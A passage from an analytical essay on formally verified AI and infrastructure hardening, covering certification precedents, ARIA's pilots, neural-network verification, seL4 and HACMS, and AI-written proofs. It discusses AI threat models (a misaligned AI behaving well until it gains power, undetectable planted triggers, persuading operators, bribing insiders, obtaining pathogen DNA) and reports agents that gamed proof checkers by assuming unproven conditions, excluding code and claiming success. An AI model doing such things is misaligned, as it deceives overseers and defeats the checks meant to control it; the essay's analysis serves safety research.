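Under a change control plan, FDA approves the method for changing a medical device instead of each new version. This is a limited answer to the problem that troubled MIRI, how to approve a successor without examining it. FDA can approve the method alone because the device keeps its intended use, the manufacturer tests each version on data the model did not see in training, and the agency can still act against a dangerous product. None of these conditions would hold for a sovereign AI that rewrites itself after launch.

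Aviation regulators approve a complete design and issue a type certificate for it. A manufacturer that wants to alter the design classifies the change as minor or major. Major changes need the regulator's approval, and those that are extensive enough need a new type certificate.

Regulators are still developing rules for machine learning in aircraft. In a concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set objectives for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and left more autonomous AI for later. It observed that strict safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards AI built on explicit knowledge. EASA then published a regulatory proposal in November 2025, which covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). A second proposal,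 planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

Manufacturers can use both kinds of learning before approval, then freeze the model and treat any retraining as a design change. A model that kept learning in flight would fit the system badly, because it could come to differ from the approved design.

Recertification also depends on an accurate account of what has changed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a modification of an older aircraft. The MAX had a new control function that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the function more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not learn the full extent of the change. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer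 about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

An annual certificate might not have expired between the two crashes, so it should also be possible for a certificate to be suspended early if there is evidence against the model. The staged plan's runtime monitor would do this for an AI controller in operation.

Britain's offshore oil industry uses *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular surroundings. The government made them compulsory after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators have to revise the case when something important changes and review it thoroughly at least every five years. This is the closest existing practice to the staged plan, because operators have to defend both their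 assumptions and their equipment again.

Safety evidence goes out of date faster if part of the system keeps learning. Test results from March do not show how the system behaves in June, unless the safety case also limits how the learning component can change. Five years between reviews is also a long time in AI. At the rate METR estimated in January, the length of the tasks AI can complete would double about 14 times in that period.

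### Does renewal let people learn from failure?

Bridges are an encouraging precedent. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers could learn from collapses because they were obvious, left wreckage to study, and didn't bring down other bridges. The risk budget for AI allows each deployment a 0.001 per cent chance of catastrophe per decade, about 400 times stricter than the modern figure for bridges, and developers cannot work towards that standard by waiting for catastrophes and studying them.

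Renewal works well where small faults reveal larger ones. Suppose the model of a power grid predicts that the frequency will never fall below 49.9 Hz on an ordinary day, but on one such day it falls to 49.7 Hz. No customer loses power, but the engineers learn the model is wrong and can correct it before they renew the certificate.

Other faults can go unnoticed in normal use. A diagnostic device may miss a disease more often in one group of patients, and unless somebody follows up those patients, the certifier will repeat the mistake at each renewal. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite research showing that someone can plant a trigger in an AI model that others cannot find without breaking strong cryptography. If nobody used the trigger, years of normal operation would not reveal it.

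In some domains the first serious failure may be a catastrophe. A DNA screener could make millions of correct decisions and then approve one order for a pandemic pathogen. Its record would have been evidence about ordinary orders, but very weak evidence about an order someone designed to deceive it.

A capable AI could also behave differently once it had more power. An AI that controlled 1 per cent of a grid's batteries could gain little by disobeying. If it had harmful aims and could plan ahead, it would have good reason to behave well until it controlled enough to succeed. A safe AI would have the same clean record, so no one could use the record to tell the two apart.

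Proof helps more than experience here because it covers every action the controller could take in the model, whatever its aims. But people may build the model for a small deployment on the assumption that other controllers run the remaining 99 per cent of the batteries. That assumption would be false if the AI took over most of them, so people would need a new model and a new proof before the expansion.

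The staged plan's best protection is to keep each step small. Suppose circuit breakers outside the AI's control limit it to 0.4 GW of batteries. The worst sudden change it can make is to switch them from full discharge to full charge, a swing of 0.8 GW. A grid with enough reserve elsewhere to survive the loss of 1 GW can absorb that swing even if the AI intends harm. Engineers can test and verify the limit without understanding the AI, and they could learn from a failure that did only tolerable damage. Keeping each deployment short similarly limits how long a hidden fault can do damage.

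This protection weakens quickly as the AI's share grows. Doubling the share to 0.8 GW would allow a swing of 1.6 GW, more than the grid can survive. Engineers could pay for more reserves or give the extra batteries to a separate controller, but then they would have to consider whether the two controllers might fail together. If they doubled the share once a year, it would take seven years to get from 0.4 GW to more than 40 GW, which is longer than a medium or fast takeoff would allow. At some point during this growth, a single failure could become catastrophic, and the engineers, like the build-first team, would then have to get safety right in advance.

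Some systems are dangerous even when deployed on a small scale. If an AI screens DNA orders, one wrongly approved order could do as much harm in a pilot project as in a national service, so limiting the number of orders gives little protection. Allowing the screener to approve only sequences already known to be harmless would work better, but it would exclude most of the new research that makes synthetic DNA valuable.

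## Can regulated industries give verified AI a market?

Audits, proofs and renewals cost money, and under the staged plan customers eventually have to provide most of it. Few people would pay for a certified system if they could freely use a more capable general model. Dalrymple therefore wanted to start where reliability matters, outside entertainment, media, advertising and sales. In a power station or an operating theatre, regulation or the threat of a lawsuit can keep unreliable AI out, so a certified controller only has to outperform the method in use today. The revenue would fund better modelling and proof tools, which developers could use in harder domains.

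Suppose a grid operator using conventional software spends £100 million a year balancing supply and demand. The best uncertified AI would cut that to £80 million, and a certified AI controller would cut it to £90 million. If the regulator bars uncertified AI, the certified controller saves the operator £10 million a year and has no AI competitor.

If the regulator allows both certified and uncertified AI, liability creates a market for proof only if whoever chooses the controller pays for most of the damage it could do. Suppose the uncertified AI costs £80 million a year and the certified controller £90 million. The uncertified AI has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a blackout that costs the country £2 billion, while the certified controller's risk is negligible. The expected loss of £20 million a year raises the uncertified AI's total cost to £100 million, so the certified controller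 is the better choice for the country. But if the law limits the operator's compensation payments to £200 million, the operator's own expected loss is only £2 million a year. It would then choose the uncertified AI, at a total of £82 million, over the certified controller at £90 million.

### Choosing a first domain

ARIA's August 2024 call for application projects listed seven criteria for an early demonstration. Scientists should already understand the domain, and small differences at the start should not make its behaviour unpredictable. Unreliability should be the barrier to using AI there. There should be an existing method to compare with, and full deployment should be worth billions of pounds. The problem should come in a range of sizes, from simple to very hard, so that developers can work their way up. Finally, the data should be free of systematic bias, or the team should have a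 plan for dealing with it.

The table applies these criteria to two domains that ARIA proposed and one that it did not.

| Criterion | Grid balancing | Clinical trials | Setting interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known science | The physics is well established. | The statistics are well established, but the drug's effects are not. | Economists disagree about basic causes. |
| Predictability | Good over minutes and hours | Good for averages over many patients, poor for one patient | Poor, partly because people react to the policy |
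| Need for trust | High | High | High |
| Method to beat | Conventional control software | Established trial designs | Committees advised by economists |
| Value | Very large | Very large | Very large |
| Range of sizes | From one street to a national grid | From one small trial to many linked ones | Little, since each economy is a single large case |
| Bias in the data | Slight for physical measurements | Patients in trials may differ from those treated later. | Past data reflect past policies. |

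Grid balancing fits best, but even there a specification can omit a serious hazard. In April 2025 a blackout across Spain and Portugal led to at least eight deaths. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) cites the blackout to argue that "probably safe" is not good enough for a grid. European investigators later traced the collapse to a cascade of excessive voltages. A certificate that covers only frequency, like the one in the earlier 50 Hz example, would not have ruled out such a cascade.

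Clinical trials meet the criteria for only some claims. Suppose an AI checks a trial's results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the drug appears to work at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the drug has no effect, the chance of a false success is about 14 per cent. A proof could show that a stricter stopping rule keeps that chance at 5 per cent, because randomly assigning patients allows the calculation without any knowledge of the biology. But statisticians have had such rules since the 1970s, so the AI would also have to make trials shorter or cheaper. And nobody could prove in advance that the drug won't harm patients, since finding that out is one purpose of the trial.

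An AI that set interest rates would fail the first criterion. Its safety proof would depend on a model of the economy that many economists reject, and households and firms would change their behaviour once they understood how the AI made decisions. Ammann includes macroeconomics among the fields that ARIA's tools might eventually serve. There, the tools would make economic models easier to audit and might check them for consistency instead of correctness, but they would not certify an AI to act on its own.

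### What the application projects produced

ARIA set aside £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects of 12 to 15 months. It wanted both product developers and potential buyers to take part. The teams would find out what customers needed, collect data, and write models and specifications by hand. ARIA then planned to give two to four full-time teams a total of just over £8 million to build working products. Its most ambitious target was to have an operator using a certified system in everyday work by 2028.

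Nine teams received pilot funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the two Oxford projects dealt with AI that automates business processes. Nobuko Yoshida, Dave Parker and their colleagues planned to check such systems with PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of different outcomes in a mathematical model.

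The other, SAGEflex, was about coordinating millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, which together could offer as much flexibility as several large power stations. Controlling them all from one central computer would be hard, so the team looked at AI that makes decisions locally in each home. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, the project ran from February 2025 to May 2026. It aimed to produce a series of test problems, a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and a version of that platform that would work with ARIA's gatekeeper.

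Two of the project's researchers, Yihong Zhou and Thomas Morstyn, have since published test results for a controller for this kind of problem. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) trained 1,000 small neural networks, one for each simulated home. Each network controlled a battery, a heat pump or a generator using only local information. During training, a model of the electricity grid calculated how the homes' combined actions would affect voltages, and the training program penalised voltages outside the permitted range. Training took about 15 minutes on one workstation.

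Over 31 simulated test days, the equipment cost about 12 per cent less to run with the networks in control than under a simple baseline, in which batteries stood idle, heat pumps held a constant temperature and generators always ran at full power. This shows that the networks had learned something useful, but a company deciding whether to buy them would want a comparison with the control methods it already uses.

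The voltages matter more for safety. On one test day, networks trained without the voltage penalty let the voltage rise to 8.6 per cent above normal, exceeding the 5 per cent limit. With the penalty, the peak fell to just under 6 per cent, and the day's cost rose from $4,452 to $4,724. Training with a penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. If the specification required the voltage never to exceed the limit, a verifier would have to reject this controller.

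ARIA has also publicised a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH. Their team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and looked for promising uses of certified AI. ARIA says the team is working with industrial partners but reports no measured savings. Neither ARIA nor the Oxford researchers have published results showing a certified controller outperforming the method an industry uses now.

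When ARIA changed course, it cancelled the second phase, which would have tested whether anyone could build and sell such a controller. The commercial argument therefore remains untested in the domains ARIA first chose. ARIA did not blame the pilots, and considered extending a few of the strongest.

ARIA is spending the money on software instead. It has chosen eight cybersecurity projects to receive £22 million, about four times the budget for the pilots. ARIA deliberately left verified software out of the 2024 call because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. Success with software would therefore be weaker evidence for the original argument, especially since a company can buy a verified firewall without agreeing to let a neural network run its equipment.

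### A verified neural network that aviation did not adopt

The best-studied example of proof applied to a neural network meant for a safety-critical job comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It looks up the positions and speeds of the drone and an approaching aircraft in a large table of scores, then selects one of five instructions: no action needed, or a gentle or sharp turn left or right. In an early prototype, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft computer. In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues proposed replacing it with neural networks that were trained to reproduce the scores and needed less than 3 megabytes.

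The prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous instructions and nine values for the time until the two aircraft would be at the same altitude. Each network had five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. A network might match the table almost everywhere but, for some rare combination of inputs, send the drone straight on towards another aircraft, and testing could cover only some of the combinations.

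Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues tried to cover all of them in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network contained 300 units that are either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to their input. For any one pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear formula that a computer can analyse completely. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, which is far too many to check. Their program, also called Reluplex, started with all the units undecided and split a unit into its two cases only when it could not settle the question otherwise.

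The researchers wrote down ten rules and had the program search for inputs that would break them. One rule was that a network must never output "no action needed" when the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, and both are travelling at more than 960 feet per second. The program proved that all 42 networks to which the rule applied follow it for every one of the infinitely many combinations of inputs within those ranges. In other cases the program ran out of time or found inputs that broke a rule, which show developers what to fix.

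The proofs had several limitations. Each rule covered only some of the possible inputs and assumed that those inputs were correct. Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so its proofs were not completely reliable. Most importantly, each proof covered only a single instruction. Avoiding a collision takes a series of instructions, and the drone's response to one changes the inputs for the next.

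Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They simplified the system's task by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that follows every instruction at once and another aircraft that flies in a straight line, but they still found encounters that ended in a collision. This does not contradict the earlier proofs, because a system can satisfy all ten rules at every moment and still steer a drone into another aircraft over the course of a minute.

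In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a sensible hybrid that would use a network wherever it could be proved to agree with the original table, and the table elsewhere. This is close to ARIA's combination of a main controller and a backup. But the industry standard for ACAS Xu, published in 2020, uses tables. Smaller storage was a small benefit compared with the extra work of certifying 45 neural networks, especially since the tables already worked.

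### What aviation and energy authorities accept as evidence

Aviation regulators do accept proof for ordinary software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main international standard for aircraft software, lets a manufacturer use formal analysis in place of some tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The manufacturer must also justify every assumption and still run some tests on the real hardware. Reluplex's rounding errors would be a problem under the soundness requirement. Converging estimates, which can be too low when someone relies on them, would probably not count as formal analysis.

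Airbus had found a commercial use for proof before this supplement existed. For some of the A380's software, it proved that small units of code were correct, which saved the cost of testing each one.

Neural networks fit these standards badly. Aircraft software developers have to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but they can't do this for the individual numbers in a neural network. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA proposed another kind of evidence, called *learning assurance*. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their training data represent those conditions, document the training and measure how well the network performs on new data. They can also use formal methods to show, for example, that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried such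 methods on a network that predicts how long a mechanical bearing will last. Proof is thus one of several acceptable kinds of evidence, and a manufacturer that can satisfy EASA by testing does not have to buy a proof.

Energy rules give proof even less of an advantage. Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on AI in May 2025. It recommends good governance, risk assessment and staff training in proportion to the danger, but does not require formal proof. The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. Suppliers of such AI must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, but they don't have to provide a formal proof.

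It is also unclear how much the lack of proof holds grid operators back. The Oxford team considers it the fundamental obstacle to industrial use of this kind of AI control, though researchers funded to provide guarantees have an interest in that view. Other accounts describe more ordinary difficulties. LF Energy, an open-source software foundation for the power industry, mentions recommendations that operators cannot interpret and research software that does not fit their existing systems. In 2024 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, noted that the business case for machine learning was not yet clear to utilities. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, a survey of safe learning methods, lists large systems, uncertainty and integration with existing equipment among the unsolved problems. A certificate would help with the uncertainty, but an operator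 would still need software that works with its control room.

No grid operator appears to have announced that it uses a learned controller with a formal safety guarantee. Other industries have used learned controllers without one. In 2018 Google let an AI system adjust the cooling of several of its data centres. Both the AI system and the local controls checked its choices against safety limits set by staff, who could return to ordinary control at any time. Google reported energy savings of about 30 per cent on average. These safeguards resemble ARIA's runtime monitor and backup, but Google did not need to prove anything about the whole system before switching it on.

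### Competition from tests and from ordinary software

The commercial argument is weakest if regulators accept tests instead of the proofs that the staged plan offers. US regulators already let Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers on public roads based on simulations, trials and the company's driving record, without a formal proof that its neural networks are safe. The FDA also authorises medical AI largely on test results. In such markets, a certified product competes directly with uncertified AI, which targeting regulated industries was supposed to avoid.

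Regulators could still reward proof without making it compulsory. For example, they might let a grid operator with a certified controller keep less power in reserve, because its worst case would be better known. This would give certified products a price advantage that buyers could calculate, but it would also require the regulator to trust the model and the specification. Ammann points out that a proof has practical value only if regulators, customers and others will act on it, and so far few of them have committed to doing so.

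Certified controllers may also perform worse. Networks small enough to verify may miss opportunities that a larger one would find, and a backup that takes over whenever a proof fails gives up some savings each time. Customers can accept this if the certified system still beats their current method, but that method will improve too. Engineers can use a general AI to write better conventional control software, which contains no neural network and can go through the usual tests. In the earlier example, if such software cut the grid operator's costs from £100 million to £88 million, the operator would choose it over the certified controller, which would only cut them to £90 million.

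This competition hurts the market for certified neural networks more than the market for proofs. Conventional software is much easier to verify than neural networks, so the same general AI could write both the program and its proof. ARIA's current focus on software therefore makes commercial sense, even though it moves away from the goal of showing that powerful AI can safely control physical systems.

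Sales in one industry may not pay for progress in the next, either. ARIA's tools will be open-source by default, so a company can build a profitable grid product with them, keep its own models private and contribute nothing to the tools' upkeep. These terms help adoption, but they mean that sales need not lead to better tools unless customers, governments or charities agree to support the shared work. Ammann still lists the maintenance and governance of the tools after 2027 as an open question.

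Proof checkers, modelling languages and trained auditors could all be reused in harder domains, but knowledge about a particular domain mostly could not. For example, the equations that engineers have long used for electricity networks don't help model the people a general assistant deals with. The makers of general assistants also don't need a certificate to sell them, so even a large market for certified grid controllers would put little commercial pressure on those companies to change how they build AI.

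## Can hardened infrastructure protect the world from dangerous AI built elsewhere?

If companies keep selling general AI without certificates, everyone else can still try to limit the harm. *Hardening* means making infrastructure resistant to attack or failure, here by replacing its critical parts with formally verified ones. ARIA now relies on hardening more than on agreement. But in 2022 Yudkowsky argued that no modest, safe use of AI can stop someone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

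### The claim that no weak pivotal act exists

A weak pivotal act would be one that an AI could carry out while being too limited to endanger anyone. Yudkowsky's argument that there is no such act has four premises:

1. Once one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others soon will too, because powerful chips are widespread and researchers keep publishing better methods. Yudkowsky guessed that five more groups would manage it within two years.
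2. A careful group does not remove this danger by building only a harmless AI, or none at all. It has to stop the other groups.
3. People cannot stop those groups unaided, because the groups will resist and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. The careful group therefore needs an AI that can do things its makers could not have worked out for themselves.
4. An AI with that much ability is not safe merely because it is weak. The skills it needs for the decisive task would also let it kill people or make itself more powerful.

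So any AI able to stop the others is dangerous unless its makers have made it safe in some other way, and they have to succeed the first time they run it. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would take, not as a recommendation.

Hardening gives a reason to doubt the third premise. People know how to do some protective work but leave it undone because it takes too much labour. For example, engineers have known for years how to prove that the core of an operating system is correct, but they rarely do so. An AI that did this work with little human labour would have to be very good at finding proofs, but it would not have to outwit anyone or make plans in the outside world. The fourth premise still partly applies, because an AI that can find out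 why a program fails to meet its specification can also find flaws for an attacker to use.

But easily produced proofs could only limit what a dangerous AI did once it was built, not stop anyone from building it. They therefore do not refute Yudkowsky's claim, which is about prevention. The definition of a pivotal act given earlier is broader, since it requires only that unsafe AI built by others no longer threatens everyone. Strong enough defences would meet that condition even if others kept building such AI.

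Limiting the damage from dangerous AI is a much larger job than controlling the places where anyone could build it. People have to protect everything whose loss could be catastrophic, and keep it protected as attackers improve. But protecting each thing requires only its owner's consent.

### What defenders would harden

Several examples in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues are projects of this kind. In one, an AI works out what an old program is meant to do, agrees a specification with the people who rely on it, and writes a replacement with a proof that it meets the specification. Working out what the program is meant to do may be the hardest step, because the old code contains its programmers' mistakes and users may have come to depend on behaviour that looks like a mistake.

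The DNA screener described earlier is another example. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that allocates work in a data centre. Its specification would cover business agreements, protection against intruders and any legal limit on computing power. This system could help prevent a dangerous AI by refusing unauthorised training runs. But lawmakers have to pass the limit, and data centre owners have to install the system. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that technical solutions are not enough unless people adopt them globally.

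They also expect some useful partial successes. Remote kill switches, verified sensors and geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area, may be feasible even if nobody ever verifies a general AI.

The verified firewall that Dalrymple proposed to ARIA in November 2025 would be a partial success of this sort. Many power grids, water systems and air traffic control systems that once sent their signals along dedicated wires now send them over the internet. The firewall would secure the connection between two points, such as a control room and a substation. Its main task would presumably be to discard every message that did not come from the other end. A proof could show that no message, however cleverly constructed, makes it do anything else.

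Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made the broadest case for this approach. In November 2023 he proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, deliberately speeding up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His examples included secure software and hardware, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines to protect against pandemics, and tools that help people judge what is true. He preferred defences that need no central authority, since a body powerful enough to protect everyone could also oppress them. In this respect his proposal is the opposite of Yudkowsky's original plan for a single Friendly AI.

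### Attacks on a verified helicopter

The best evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its director, Kathleen Fisher, was ARIA's incoming chief executive when Dalrymple proposed the firewall. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the programme began by giving a Red Team of professional hackers six weeks and full access to the software and documents of several vehicles. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one demonstration, they connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

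The researchers then had three 18-month phases to make the vehicles secure, and the Red Team attacked again at the end of each. In the first phase they replaced much of the quadcopter's software, ending up with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the code was free of memory errors, which attackers often exploit, and that the quadcopter would drop any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The Red Team spent another six weeks trying to break in by radio and failed.

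The second phase was closer to ordinary engineering, where replacing everything is impractical. The team added a camera application running on Linux and left both unverified. A verified program called seL4 separated them from the software that communicated with the ground. The Red Team started with administrator access to the Linux part, as if a break-in had already succeeded. The attackers destroyed the camera application during a flight, but they could not reach anything that kept the quadcopter in the air.

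Boeing's engineers applied the same methods to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, reports that in 2013 the Red Team could have crashed the original version or sent it wherever they liked. In February 2017 the modified helicopter flew a course near Mesa, Arizona, under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight's safety. The article mentions one safety pilot on board, while DARPA says there were two test pilots.

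Work on the aircraft cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, and invited attendees to attack it. They failed too, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), whose research group helped build it.

These attackers had advantages that few real attackers have, including the source code and, in the later tests, a foothold inside the aircraft. But HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and it did not cover radio jamming. The vehicles also started with weak defences, and the quadcopter started with none. The researchers both redesigned the quadcopter's software and proved properties of it, and they do not describe testing a vehicle that had the new design without the proofs. The tests are good evidence for combining redesign with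 proof, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from proof.

### What seL4 cost, and what its proofs assume

seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that needs full control of the machine. It decides which programs may read or change which parts of memory. Fisher and colleagues report that its developers wrote about 10,000 lines of code in two person-years. Proving that the code matches its specification took another 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof, or 48 for each line of code. The developers spent nine more person-years on the tools. The proof cost little in speed, since a standard message between two programs takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 in an unverified kernel.

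At the same rate, proving a million lines of code correct would take 1,100 person-years. In 2006 there were fewer than 5,000 experts in these methods worldwide, according to a study that Fisher and colleagues cite. They regard seL4 as an unusually laborious case, but they still think it unlikely that anyone will ever verify all software so thoroughly. They advise verifying the parts on which the security of everything else depends. This is how Little Bird could fly safely although most of its software was unverified. seL4's developers have proved that no program can gain more access than the system's policy allows, or change data that the policy bars it from changing.

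These theorems assume that the hardware works as intended, but real memory chips sometimes don't. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory so rapidly that electrical interference changes bits in a neighbouring row, which the program has no permission to write to. This can change the kernel's own data even if the kernel follows its rules perfectly.

The configuration must also be right. A system such as Little Bird's contains tens of thousands of permissions and other items that the kernel manages, and one mistaken permission could let an attacker through. seL4's developers wrote a tool that generates the configuration from a simple description of which components may communicate, along with a proof that the configuration matches the description. A further proof shows that the system starts up in this configuration, but it covers only a precise model of the start-up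 program, not yet the program's actual code.

The proofs also do not cover timing leaks, where a program might learn a secret by measuring how long another program takes to do something. There is also no single theorem that the whole helicopter is secure, so people have to use an informal argument to combine the theorems about its parts.

Software with a correctness proof can still have bugs in the parts the proof doesn't cover. The compiler CompCert comes with a proof that it translates programs correctly. When the computer scientist John Regehr tested a range of compilers with random programs, he found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in the description of the hardware. He found none in the verified part after about six years of processor time. The proof made that part remarkably reliable, but an attacker would also look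 for faults outside it.

### How well does AI write verified code?

Labour was the main obstacle to large-scale hardening, and AI is reducing the amount needed. Besides the success rates for Dafny, Verus and Lean given earlier, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score on the easier task of proving an existing Dafny program correct rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. But most of the benchmark's tasks involved a single function, and a few specifications were so loose that a trivial program could satisfy them.

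Software that protects infrastructure contains many functions that depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test built from 43 real software projects translated into Lean. An AI agent had 90 minutes per project to write the missing code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, finished 27 of the 43, while Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. These scores are probably out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models.

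The best agent met 87 per cent of the individual specifications. A project has about 63 on average, so if failures were random, the chance of meeting all of them would be about 1 in 5,000. The agent did far better because its failures came in clusters. Nine of its 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left. These typically depended on a few general facts about the whole program that the agent had not discovered, and more attempts at each proof would not have helped without them.

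AI still cannot verify some systems that people have verified. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a theorem from the seL4 project that language models could not prove, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker.

The most practical evidence comes from *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), a report by an engineer at the German security company secunet. It describes how AI agents wrote about 78,000 lines of code for encryption, secure internet connections and a messaging client. A proof tool confirmed all 49,280 conditions that it generated from the code. For one encryption method, Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for comparable work. From this he estimates that the labour fell by a factor of 20 to 40.

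That estimate rests on one comparison, and his company sells secure software. For most of the programs, including the one in the comparison, the agents also proved much less than seL4's developers had. They showed that these programs would never crash or read outside their own memory, but not that they computed the right results. So it would be a mistake to estimate the effort for a proof like seL4's by dividing its 11 person-years by 20.

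One informative failure occurred in a program for secure remote connections, where an agent put two items in the wrong order when it calculated an encryption key. The program passed every proof because no specification covered the order. The mistake became apparent only when the program could not exchange encrypted messages with standard software.

Another time, an agent could not prove some conditions, so it told the proof tool to assume them and reported success. When Philipp forbade this, the agent began to exclude pieces of code from the proof. He could not ban exclusions outright, because some code has to communicate with unverified software. Ye and colleagues also had to screen for cheating, which accounted for 14 per cent of the specifications that their best agent failed to meet. A sound proof checker makes such tricks visible only if somebody also checks what the proof assumes and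 leaves out.

### Attackers improve too

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in 2026 that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own was growing quickly, and faster than its earlier measurements had suggested. The HACMS results are from an earlier period, when human attackers had six weeks for each test. Thousands of AI agents could search for flaws without a break, and they might find some in the hardware or configuration that the Red Team missed. However capable they were, they could not find a memory error in code correctly proved to have none, so in this narrow respect a proof has an advantage over any defence that depends on outsmarting the attacker.

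Proofs protect only the machines they cover, and replacing old equipment is slow. Suppose a water company has 100 internet-connected devices, each with a 10 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker in, and any one of them gives access to the pumps. A break-in within a year is almost certain. If the company replaces 80 of the devices with verified ones that nobody can break into, the chance is still 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. With five old devices left, it is 41 per cent. Most of the benefit comes near the end of the work, which is a problem if the company is trying to finish before dangerous AI arrives.

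The lesson of Little Bird is to avoid that race where possible. If the company puts one verified barrier between the pumps and all 100 devices, an attacker can take over any device and still not reach the pumps. Installing the barrier might take months instead of years. The company's other computers would remain exposed, so an attacker could still steal its customer records or stop it from sending out bills. A society can survive that kind of damage, and hardening is meant to keep the damage at that level.

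Even without proofs, defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws in old software before attackers find them. But each repair has to reach every machine that runs the software, and many industrial machines run for decades without updates.

### Routes that verified software leaves open

A dangerous AI could persuade an operator to do what it wants instead of breaking into a system. HACMS's researchers proved that the quadcopter would eventually act on every properly formed message with valid credentials that reached it. This requirement is sensible because a pilot wants the aircraft to obey, but it also means the aircraft would obey a pilot whom an AI had deceived. Limiting the orders an aircraft will carry out gives some protection. In the third phase, the researchers added verified geofencing, which kept the aircraft inside a permitted area whatever orders it received. But such limits work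 only for harms that engineers can define in advance, and they can't constrain a minister who takes advice from an AI.

Insiders pose a related problem. The helicopter survived a virus that a maintenance worker might have brought aboard, because the virus ended up in an isolated part of the system. Someone who holds the encryption keys or writes the specifications has much more power than a maintenance worker. If an AI bribed or blackmailed such a person, the system could end up with a valid proof of the wrong property.

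Honest mistakes can have the same effect. In Philipp's example, the requirement missing from the key calculation did no harm because the program didn't work at all. If the missing requirement had been about who may shut down a pump, the program might have worked normally until an attacker noticed the gap.

Biology is the most serious gap, because secure software cannot stop a pathogen from infecting people. In Yudkowsky's example of how a superintelligence might kill everyone, the AI starts by ordering DNA from a company that makes it and bribing or persuading someone to handle the delivery. Screening DNA orders would obstruct this route only if every supplier took part, because the AI could place a dangerous order with any supplier that didn't. Buterin favours measures such as cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines, which work wherever the pathogen was made and also against natural epidemics.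 But these measures take years to put in place, and a pathogen designed to defeat vaccines might spread before a new vaccine was ready.

An AI could also gain power lawfully, by running profitable companies or by making itself indispensable to a government. A firewall would not stop this, because the firewall's owners would want to receive the AI's messages.

### Does hardening end the danger or only postpone it?

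Defences would end the acute risk period only if they held against any AI that anyone might build, for as long as people were free to build it. The evidence comes nowhere near showing that they could. HACMS protected a few vehicles from human attackers, and AI can so far verify some projects of moderate size. Neither result covers attacks that use persuasion or disease.

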